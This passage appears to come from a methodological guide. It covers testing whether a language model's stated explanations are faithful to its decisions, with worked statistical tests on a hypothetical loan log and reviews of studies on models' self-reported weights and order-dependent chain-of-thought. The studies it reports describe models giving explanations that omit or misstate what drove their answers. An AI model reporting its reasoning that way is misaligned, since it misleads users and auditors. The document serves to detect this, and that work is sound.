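The regressions need their own widths and penalties. Zhang and colleagues warn that overly large values smooth away real patterns and cause false rejections, while overly small values fit noise and reduce power. Leave-one-out validation, which predicts each training case from all the others, is a reasonable way to choose both settings.

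**Sample size.** A log of 400 applications with exact incomes is probably too short for KCI. Half of it would leave 200 training cases, and false rejections became common at that number in some simulations by He and colleagues. Their 1,000 cases were enough for one smooth conditioning variable, but more variables would need more cases. Each added conditioning variable also reduced power in simulations by Zhang and colleagues.

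**Running time and memory.** KCI's running time typically grows with the cube of the sample size, according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), so a log a hundred times as long would take about a million times as long to analyse. For 40,000 applications, a single similarity table has 1.6 billion entries and takes up about 13 gigabytes. Two faster tests, RCIT and RCoT, replace the infinite feature list with a limited number of random features. This makes long logs manageable but doesn't fix inaccurate regressions.

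**Simpler tests.** If the model sees only a few income bands, the researcher can use kernels without the regressions. They compute a kernel measure of dependence within each band and set the threshold by shuffling areas within bands. This test handles whole texts and keeps its significance level exactly. If the share of applicants from A at each income is known, drawing synthetic areas instead of shuffling works in the same way.

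The researcher can also use the projected covariance measure if incomes are exact and the area is a yes/no variable. Conditional independence is symmetric, so they can swap the roles of E and U and test whether the explanation helps predict the area once income is known. They train a classifier on the incomes and explanations in one half of the log, then test in the other half whether the text improves its predictions. This method still requires good regressions on income, but it doesn't require a kernel for the text, and the words most useful to the classifier can suggest what differs between the explanations.

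For a yes/no or numerical E, the GCM is usually the better first choice. In the circle simulation, its false-positive rate stayed at the chosen level and it detected nearly all the real dependence with only 100 training and 100 test cases. Zhang and colleagues found that even ordinary partial correlation misses far less dependence than KCI when all relationships are linear and all variables are normally distributed. KCI is most useful when the explanations differ in ways that no code or score captures and the log is long enough to train both regressions well.

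## What studies comparing stated reasons with decisions have found

Some studies of language models borrow a method that psychologists have used for decades to compare people's stated reasons with their decisions. In this method, called policy capturing, a researcher collects many decisions by one judge and regresses them on the cues, which are the recorded facts the judge could see. The coefficients estimate how much weight each cue had. The researcher then asks the judge how much each cue mattered and compares the answers with the estimated weights.

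A loan officer who says that area had no weight is claiming that the decisions D don't depend on area U once the cited cues C are taken into account, or D ⟂ U | C. If a regression describes the effects of the other cues well, a coefficient on area that is clearly different from zero contradicts this claim. Policy capturing doesn't normally test anything about the explanation E, because the judge reports one set of weights for the whole job instead of a reason for each case.

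*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. The average correlation between judges' decisions and a linear regression's predictions was 0.80, so a typical regression left about 36% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation comes from judges' inconsistency, but judges also seem to use information that researchers didn't record. If an unrecorded cue affects both the judgment and the right answer, the regressions for the two err in the same direction. A cue with a nonlinear effect can also cause this. The correlation between these errors averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the values of the cues, and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, as a language model reading a letter must.

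### The dispute over self-insight

In the early 1970s, reviewers of this research concluded that people are usually inaccurate when they report how much weight they give each cue. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, disputed this conclusion, which other psychologists were still citing. Much of the disagreement arose because the cues were correlated, which makes different measures of a cue's weight give different results.

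John and Edwards describe an experiment by Schmitt, also from 1978, in which people learned to predict an outcome from correlated cues. In one version the correct regression weights were 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40, although each cue alone had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 with the outcome. The participants reported nearly equal weights, which are close to the simple correlations but far from the regression weights. Whether they had self-insight therefore depends on which of the two is the benchmark.

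Correlated cues also make bad reports hard to detect. Suppose one loan officer gives income three times the weight of credit score, and another does the reverse. If the two cues vary equally and are uncorrelated, the officers' ratings have a correlation of 0.6. If the cues have a correlation of 0.8, the ratings have a correlation of 0.95. Either officer could then report the other's weights, and those weights would fit the officer's own ratings almost as well as the true ones.

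*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for using raw regression weights, which give the expected change in the rating when one cue rises by one unit. Suppose an officer adds one point for every extra $10,000 of income. An increase of one standard deviation in income adds two points in a log where the standard deviation is $20,000, but only half a point where it is $5,000. A standardised weight would therefore make income look less important in the second log, even though the officer's rule is the same in both. The researchers tested their argument on 14 people, who judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly between patterns, while simple correlations and standardised weights did.

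Fourteen people are too few to establish that something stays constant, but the argument doesn't really depend on the experiment. If the officer's rule is linear and the regression includes every cue, the raw weights describe the rule rather than the sample. But points per dollar and points per year of employment are in different units, so ranking them requires choosing a range for each cue. Correlation between cues also makes the estimates less precise. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are 2.3 times as large as if the cues were uncorrelated.

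John and Edwards avoided the problem by generating nearly uncorrelated cues. In their first experiment, nine students guessed the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of four attributes and saw the true price after each guess. In the price formula, carat weight counted four times as much as clarity and eight times as much as colour. Afterwards the students ranked the four attributes and said how many times more important one was than another.

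Over the last 50 diamonds, predictions from weights fitted to a student's guesses had a median correlation of 0.80 with those guesses. Predictions from the weights that students reported reached 0.70, and those from their simple rankings reached 0.72. But for three of the nine students, the reported weights did not fit their own guesses. Across two experiments with 17 students, John and Edwards found that reported weights came close to the formula the students had been taught. They call this "strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes". That overstates the result, since a student who has learned the formula can recite it whether or not it guided the guesses. The relevant comparison is with the students' own guesses, where the results were more mixed.

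More recent work also suggests that people report their reasons fairly accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) puts the highest correlation observed between people's reported and fitted weights at about 0.80, in a 2025 study by Morris and others. This result is not typical, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people know almost nothing about what guides their choices.

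### Language models as credit officers

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used policy capturing to compare language models with the organisations they might work for. One of their two tasks used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The other used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 attributes each, including age, loan duration, housing, sex combined with marital status, and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The researchers passed these attributes on unchanged, so the credit records are natural data.

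Five models classified each applicant as a good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett standardised the applicants' attributes and fitted a ridge logistic regression, which penalises large coefficients, to each model's decisions and to the organisation's. For these comparisons they used 600 applicants, half of whom the organisation had classified as good risks. They scaled each set of coefficients to the same overall length and measured an attribute's weight as its share of that length.

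The organisation's past decisions gave personal status and sex a weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status a weight of 0.13. Those weights are similar to the 0.17 for length of employment and the 0.16 for housing. The models' averages were lower, at 0.08 for personal status and sex and 0.11 for foreign-worker status. The researchers then described the organisation's weights to the models and asked for new decisions. The models gave more weight to ordinary financial cues, such as the state of the applicant's checking account, which rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but not to the two protected attributes. The weight on foreign-worker status changed as follows:

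| Model | Without the organisation's weights | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Part of the fall occurs because when one attribute's share of a fixed length rises, other shares have to shrink. This effect is probably too small to explain the full drop from 0.15 to 0.03.

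The models also labelled how heavily they weighted each attribute in each case. Claude labelled foreign-worker status "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast this with the fitted weights, which they read as showing that the models under-use protected attributes, and conclude that stated reasoning and behaviour diverge. They report the figure only for Claude, and for Claude the contrast depends on the condition. A "HIGH" label is hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.03, but without the organisation's weights, Claude's weight was 0.15, above the organisation's 0.13 and close to the weights of attributes that anyone would expect to matter. Any mismatch would also be unusual, because the model would be claiming to rely on a sensitive attribute more than it did. Most of the unfaithful explanations described so far left out a factor that mattered.

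The regression concerns D and estimates the weight of each recorded attribute while holding the others fixed. Its advantage is that the models saw only a structured profile, which leaves little room for unlabelled properties of the text to affect the estimates. A linear rule also described the models well. Given one applicant a model had approved and one it had refused, the regression scored the approved applicant higher 91% to 94% of the time.

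Correlated attributes remain a problem, and the ridge penalty adds to it by spreading weight among them. For example, if a judge uses only one of two standardised cues that have a correlation of 0.9, and gives it a weight of 1, a linear regression with a modest ridge penalty (0.1 per case) assigns about 0.73 to the used cue and 0.23 to the unused one. A protected attribute could gain weight from a legitimate one in this way, or lose weight to it. A linear regression would also fail to show that a model counts foreign-worker status only against applicants who want large loans.

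The weights are also estimates, so a share above zero doesn't show that a model used an attribute. Chance alone would move the coefficients of an ignored attribute away from zero. This chance variation is considerable for DeepSeek, which approved only 33 of the 600 applicants (5.5%).

### Weights that researchers taught to a model

With natural data, nobody knows the true weights, so a gap between the stated and fitted weights could come from the regression. Plunkett and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, on 50 choices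 by each character. The training examples never showed the weights.

Next, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression estimated the weights behind these choices. The fitted weights correlated with the taught ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned them. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations that did not show the earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

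These correlations are well above chance but not high. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Each set of five weights was fitted to 50 choices, so noise in the estimates lowers the correlation somewhat. But if the noise is random, the fitted weights' correlation of 0.84 with the taught weights limits how large the noise can be, and perfect estimates would raise 0.54 to at most 0.54/0.84, or 0.64.

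Guesswork explains very little of the agreement. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the answers had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the fitted weights, which those models had not learned. Further fine-tuning the trained models on examples of accurate reports raised their correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights were not in those examples.

It also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own idea of what someone would like. Correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This case is closer to ordinary use, but guesswork is harder to rule out because a model's untrained preferences, such as for larger condos, probably follow common sense, so another model with the same common sense might guess them.

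Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the correlations for the taught weights and call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They object that fine-tuning may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves, in which case the model would be retrieving a fact about itself rather than observing its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same possibility. This distinction usually makes little difference to someone who only wants accurate reports. It could matter in unusual cases, though, because a model that recites a stored description of its habits would give the same description when it departs from them.

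Singh and colleagues also show why a control for guesswork is essential. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activations, which looked like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only a basic numerical encoding of the input words, and these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

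Like policy capturing, Plunkett and colleagues' experiment concerns D. It compares the decisions with a general report and holds the other four attributes fixed in the regression. Confounding is hardly an issue because the researchers assigned the attributes of every option. In natural data, by contrast, income, area and employer are correlated. The study shows that a model can report its weights moderately well when asked for numbers, but not that it will mention the same factors unprompted when it explains a particular decision.

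### The same question in two orders

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on hidden biases in loan decisions, examined the reasoning models write when the prompt contains no hint or planted bias. The researchers asked models plainly worded questions comparing two things, such as whether one film came out later than another. They then swapped the two things, which reversed the correct yes-or-no answer.

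Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no in 126 of 200 runs when asked the reverse, whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one response it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

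In this experiment C is the facts that the reasoning cites, U is the order of the two names, and D can record whether the answer is correct. If the model applied one rule to the same facts, it would be right equally often in both orders. The researchers took ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two orders.
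2. Over all questions of the same type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
3. The order with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

They tested 4,834 pairs. The rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
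| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 0.29–0.65% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

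The newest of these models date from 2025, so the figures should not be used as estimates for current models. Later models do not necessarily do better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the rate of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for much longer raised its rate from 0.04% to 0.25%, apparently because it invented reasons in cases where it had previously declined to answer.

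The three conditions are a sorting rule, not a statistical test with a known significance level. A model that knew none of the answers and said yes 60% of the time would meet them for about one pair in eight. Its answers would depend on the form of the question, but much more weakly than the word "unfaithful" suggests. The researchers collected 100 responses per question only for the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. On average, 76% of those models' unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

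Ambiguous questions are a more serious concern for the low rates. An earlier version of the study, with a weaker filter for ambiguity, gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. After the final filter, one of the researchers checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and judged about 2% of them ambiguous. An ambiguous pair doesn't necessarily meet the three conditions, but a rate of 0.4% could come largely from such pairs. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are too high to be explained this way, and they stayed at 9.06% and 4.72% on a new set of places chosen to make the geographical comparisons clearer.

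Arcuschin and colleagues also had a model read the reasoning in the unfaithful pairs. In a median of 52% of pairs, the stated facts differed but the line of argument did not. For instance, the same film was given two different release dates. In 18%, the argument changed but the facts did not. These observations concern E because the explanation's content varied with the order of the names, which the explanation never mentioned. However, the researchers had already selected the pairs by their answers, so the percentages do not describe explanations in general.

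Comparing each question with its own reversal holds the two things and the property fixed, which removes most confounding. The order of the names could still affect which release date the model recalls, and its stated reasoning might then be faithful but start from a wrong date. This wouldn't explain the 18% with unchanged facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also predict much of the lean towards yes or no from the model's internal activations before it wrote any reasoning, which suggests that the lean came first.

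The questions are worded naturally, but the researchers built them from templates and reversed them. They say the questions do not come from real users. The same design would not work on a lender's log, because a loan application has no reversed version.

### Explanations as the outcome

None of these studies formally tests E ⟂ U | C on unedited inputs. Weller and Barkett describe a similar design but leave it to future work. A second model would mark which attributes each explanation presents as influential, and a regression would relate those marks to the applicants' attributes. Explanations would fail the test if they cited credit history more often for foreign workers than for other applicants with the same credit history.

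The German Credit records would suit such a test because several attributes are categorical. If explanations cited only credit history, a researcher could shuffle foreign-worker status among applicants in the same credit-history category and would not need regression. But a model that sees 20 attributes will probably cite several at once, and C then has to include all of them. Five attributes with three values each would leave only about four applicants per combination in a dataset of 1,000, so the researcher would probably have to use a regression-based test instead.

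## Checking the result and stating what it shows

A p-value from a regression-based test is only as reliable as the regressions, and it doesn't measure how reliable they are. The researcher can check this by running the same test on altered copies of the log where the right answer is known.

### Calibrating on simulated areas

To create a log in which E ⟂ U | C holds, the researcher keeps every applicant's income and explanation and replaces the areas:

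1. Estimate q(c), the share of applicants with income c who live in A.
2. Give each applicant a random area, choosing A with probability q(income).
3. Run the whole test on this log, including the regressions and any tuning.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count the rejections.

The simulated areas depend only on income, so every rejection is a false alarm. In 1,000 simulated logs, a 5% test should reject about 50 times, and any count from 37 to 63 could be due to chance. The conditional randomisation test computes its p-value from the same kind of synthetic areas, so if the calibrated test rejects too often, the researcher can raise its cutoff to the value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulated logs.

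This check depends on q, and a poor estimate of q can hide the problem the check is meant to find. In the earlier housing example, a linear regression almost always raises a false alarm because it misses the sharp drop at $30,000. If the researcher also fits q with a straight line, the simulated areas no longer have the drop, and the same regression rejects only about 6% of the time. The method for estimating q should therefore be more flexible than the regressions under test. Comparing q with the actual share from A in narrow income bands also helps.

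This check cannot detect errors in recorded income, because the simulated areas depend on the recorded income while the real areas depend on the true income. If 10% of the income labels are wrong, the test could pass the check and still raise a false alarm on about three in four real logs. To catch this problem, the researcher has to verify labels by hand or include labelling errors in the simulation.

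### Planting a dependence of known size

A test with the right false alarm rate may still be too weak to detect a real gap. To measure its power, the researcher starts from a simulated log and adds a gap between the areas. Among low-income applicants, they pick someone from B whose explanation cites income and someone from A whose explanation doesn't, and swap the two explanations. In the log of 400, each swap widens that gap by about three points.

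For the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test at the 5% level, with areas shuffled within income bands before each round of swaps, the approximate results are:

| Swaps | Average gap among low incomes | Logs in which the test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 5% |
| 3 | 9 points | 19% |
| 5 | 16 points | 43% |
| 8 | 25 points | 81% |
| 10 | 31 points | 94% |

A test on a log of this size will usually detect a gap of 25 points but will miss a gap of nine points about four times in five.

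Planting the dependence in the model tests the coding of explanations as well as the statistics, whereas swapping rows in a table tests only the statistics. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for their pipeline that searches for unmentioned biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour 20 factors, secretly in some runs and openly in others. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the coder mistook related terms in ordinary financial reasoning for citations of the factor, an error that simulation on a finished table would not have revealed.

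### A factor that cannot matter

Next, the researcher runs a negative control, a test on a factor that can't have influenced the model because the model never received it. The factor should correlate with income roughly as area does. One example is whether the lender's contact records, which the model doesn't see, list a landline. A random number is a poor choice because it is unrelated to income, so even a badly confounded test would pass. The factor must also predate the model's output. A later complaint from the applicant would be unsuitable because the decision may have caused it.

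If the explanations depend on income alone, they should be independent of whether the applicant has a landline, given income. If the test rejects this independence, then the test or the income labels are faulty, or the explanations vary with another property of the application that is correlated with having a landline, such as age. If the landline gap is as large as the area gap, there is little reason to single out area.

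### Another test and another conditioning set

On the dependent version of the 400 applications, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test gave a p-value of 0.005, the shuffle 0.008 and the generalised covariance measure (GCM) 0.015. This agreement is reassuring but expected, since all three tests compare the same people within the same two income bands. With exact incomes instead of bands, agreement is stronger evidence if the tests rely on different assumptions, as the GCM and shuffling between neighbours do. If only one of these two rejects the null hypothesis, calibrating both on the same simulated logs may show whether that test gives too many false positives or the other has too little power.

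Changing the conditioning set can show whether a property such as loan size accounts for the gap, but it doesn't check the test itself. The researcher should name one test and one conditioning set as the main analysis before looking at the explanations, and report the others as checks.

If a language model proposed the factors or labelled the data, that step needs repeating too. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan pipeline on one model with five random seeds. The pipeline found a gender bias in all five runs and a preference for proficient English in four. No two runs found opposite biases.

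### How well unedited texts reproduce the effect of an edit

If the model is still available, the researcher can edit the area in some of the applications and compare the effect with the gap in the unedited log. When the two disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. Three studies have compared estimates from existing texts with a reference effect, but all three measured effects on a model's decision D, not on its explanation.

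*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The reference effect was the change in a classifier's predicted probabilities between two versions of a review. The researchers then tried to estimate that change without using the second version.

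For a BERT classifier that predicted only whether a review was positive or negative, random guessing had an average error of 0.60, and the raw difference between reviews with, for example, good and bad food had an error of 0.51. Controlling for the other aspects reduced the error much further, to 0.31 with a regression that held them fixed and to 0.19 with matching, which paired each review with a different one that had the desired labels. Controlling helped less when the classifier predicted one to five stars. The errors were then 0.94 for guessing, 0.82 for the raw difference, 0.74 for regression and 0.81 for matching.

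Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used the same reviews to compare matching with edits written by language models. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues replaced the human edits with simulated ones. They had GPT-4o write nurse interviews, medical forum posts and job applicants' statements from a known causal graph, and then write each text again after a change to one property and its consequences. Both studies averaged three measures of error over five models:

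| How the method approximates the changed text | Error against human edits | Error against simulated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a language model | 0.28–0.32 | 0.55 |
| Match on predicted labels | 0.58 | 0.44–0.45 |
| Match on general similarity of the text | 0.59 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Match on a representation trained to predict the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The studies used different texts and models, so the errors are comparable only within a column, but the best method in each column is the worst in the other. Toker and colleagues explain the poor results of language-model edits by noting that people and language models both change as little of a text as possible. Edits that look human therefore score well against human references, whether or not they reflect how the texts came about. A similar objection applies to their own benchmark, because the matched texts came from the same GPT-4o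 process as the reference texts, while a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the edits. Each benchmark may favour texts produced in the same way as its reference.

Both references have weaknesses. In CEBaB, a majority of checkers confirmed the intended change in 99% of the edits, but many edits rewrote much of the review. LIBERTy's reference effects are exact for its own causal graphs, but the researchers chose those graphs and the texts are synthetic. Human readers found 94% of the intended properties in the texts overall, but only 85% in the job applicants' statements. A simulated change in a nurse's age can also change her years of experience, so the reference effect is not the effect of age alone.

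Matching often fails because no close counterpart exists. When Gat and colleagues added the true human edits to the pool of candidates, the error of their own matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Averaging over ten matches instead of one also reduced the error of matching on labels, from 0.58 to 0.49. In LIBERTy, the best matching method had an error of 0.16 when explaining a DeBERTa classifier, the same kind of model it used to find matches. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for edits.

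All these errors concern individual texts, but a test of E ⟂ U | C needs only averages, which are easier to estimate. When Toker and colleagues ranked properties by their average effect, the best matching method ordered 85% of pairs correctly, while edits ordered 61% correctly. A researcher with both kinds of evidence should not automatically trust the edits over the unedited log. The two go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone.

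### Following up a rejection with edited pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline also accepts factors that a person proposes, so it can be used to test area further after a test on natural data has flagged it. Once the judge has vetted the edits, the pipeline starts with about 200 inputs, each in two versions, and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is already very strong or if the chance of reaching significance drops below 1%. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost, and strict cutoffs in the early stages keep the repeated testing from adding false positives.

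The pipeline applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the output changed. If the factor has no effect, random variation between runs should produce changes in both directions equally often. The pipeline reports a bias if the decisions shift significantly and no more than 30% of the responses in the changed pairs cite the factor.

To follow up a test on E, the researcher compares explanations instead of decisions. Suppose they edit 100 of the low-income applications so that each has a version from A and a version from B. In 22 pairs only the A version's explanation cites income, in seven only the B version's does, and in the other 71 there is no difference. The statistic is

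(22 − 7)² ÷ (22 + 7) = 7.8,

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Moving an applicant from B to A raises the rate by 15 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 25. The gap in the unedited log was 25 points with an interval from 9 to 41, so the two results are compatible. The edits suggest that area itself has an effect, but they leave open whether it explains the whole gap.

The confidence interval has to take the pairing into account. All 52 biases that Arcuschin and colleagues reported passed their corrected test, but only 35 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. They calculated the intervals with a method designed for two separate groups, which probably made them too wide. For the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, their interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 percentage points, but their p-value implies an interval closer to 2 to 5.

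They also suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests screen out borderline results, but this seems mistaken. Screening shortens the list of biases, but the estimates that pass tend to be too large, because an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to pass. A fresh sample would give a fairer estimate.

### What a rejection can mean

A rejection of E ⟂ U | C has several possible causes, and the checks help to tell them apart:

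| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Area affects the explanation | Editing only the area changes the explanation |
| Another property that goes with area affects it | The gap shrinks when that property is held fixed, and editing the area does little |
| Recorded incomes are wrong or too coarse | The gap shrinks after relabelling or with finer income data |
| The test rejects too often | It also rejects on many simulated logs, or a better calibrated test disagrees |

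If area or a correlated property causes the gap, the explanation "because of low income" is incomplete. A gap caused by bad labels or a bad test isn't evidence for or against the explanation. Several causes can be present at once, so finding some label errors doesn't rule out the model as a cause unless correcting them removes the gap.

### What a non-rejection can mean

A failure to reject may mean that the explanations are selective, that the log is too short, or that the test can't detect the kind of dependence that exists. An interval shows how large a gap is consistent with the data.

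In the version of the 400 applications where the explanations depend on income alone, the observed gap among low-income applicants is exactly zero, but its 95% interval runs from −14 to +14 points. If the researcher decided beforehand that a gap of five points would matter, this log can't rule one out. With four applicants from A for every one from B, the interval extends about

1.96 ÷ √N

on either side, where N is the number of low-income applicants. Getting it down to five points would take about 1,540 of them instead of 200.

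The researcher should give an interval for each income band, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel when the bands are combined. Coding errors shrink the measured gap, so the true gap may also be somewhat larger than the interval indicates.

A kernel test on whole texts doesn't produce a gap in points, so the researcher has to report how well the test detects a planted dependence instead of giving an interval. The researcher can say, for instance, that the test would have found a certain shift in wording in 80% of logs. From this, the researcher can conclude only that a shift of this kind and size is unlikely, because the test might have missed a different kind.

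### Testing many uncited factors

With ten uncited factors, the simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each factor at 0.5%. On the 400 applications, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel p-value for area is 0.0048 before rounding, so the effect of area would be just significant. It would not be significant with the shuffle test, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A researcher who chose between these tests after seeing the results could get either answer.

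The correction for multiple testing must count every factor tested, including those dropped along the way. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so the significance level for each factor ranged from 0.16% down to about 0.03%. They calculate that with 1,600 edited pairs, and the model's output changing in 20% of them, a test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect an effect of 3.1 percentage points. At the 0.1% level, the effect must be 4.6 points to be detected with the same power, and detecting 3.1 points would take more than twice as many pairs.

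A researcher who only wants to decide which factors to follow up with edits can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the selected factors. With ten factors, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.01, the next with 0.015, and so on. It selects the last factor whose p-value is below its cutoff and all the factors before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.021, and the rest are above 0.05. This procedure selects five factors, while Bonferroni selects two. It suits screening, but the stricter Bonferroni correction is more appropriate for a public claim that a particular factor affects the explanations.

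### What to report

For the dependent version of the 400 applications, assuming that the hand checks and the negative control found no problems, a report should state:

1. **The claim and the data.** The explanations cite low income. The log contains 400 applications with one explanation each, and nobody selected cases by their outcome.
2. **The variables.** E records whether the explanation gives income as a reason. C is the income band that the model saw, and U is the area. A person checked a sample of the codes separately for each area.
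3. **The planned analysis.** The main test was Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel at the 5% level, with only income held fixed. Area was the only uncited factor tested.
4. **The size of the gap.** Among low-income applicants, explanations cited income 25 points more often in A than in B (95% interval 9 to 41). Among high-income applicants the gap was zero (−10 to 10). The p-value was 0.005.
5. **The checks.** The test rejected in 5% of simulated logs without a dependence and in 81% of those with a planted gap of 25 points. The shuffle and the GCM also rejected. Editing the area in 100 low-income applications changed the citation rate by 15 points (5 to 25).
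6. **The conclusion.** For low-income applicants, "because of low income" leaves out something that goes with area, and the edits suggest that area itself is at least part of it. For high-income applicants, the data don't rule out gaps of up to 10 points. The analysis did not test whether applicants from the two areas were refused at different rates.
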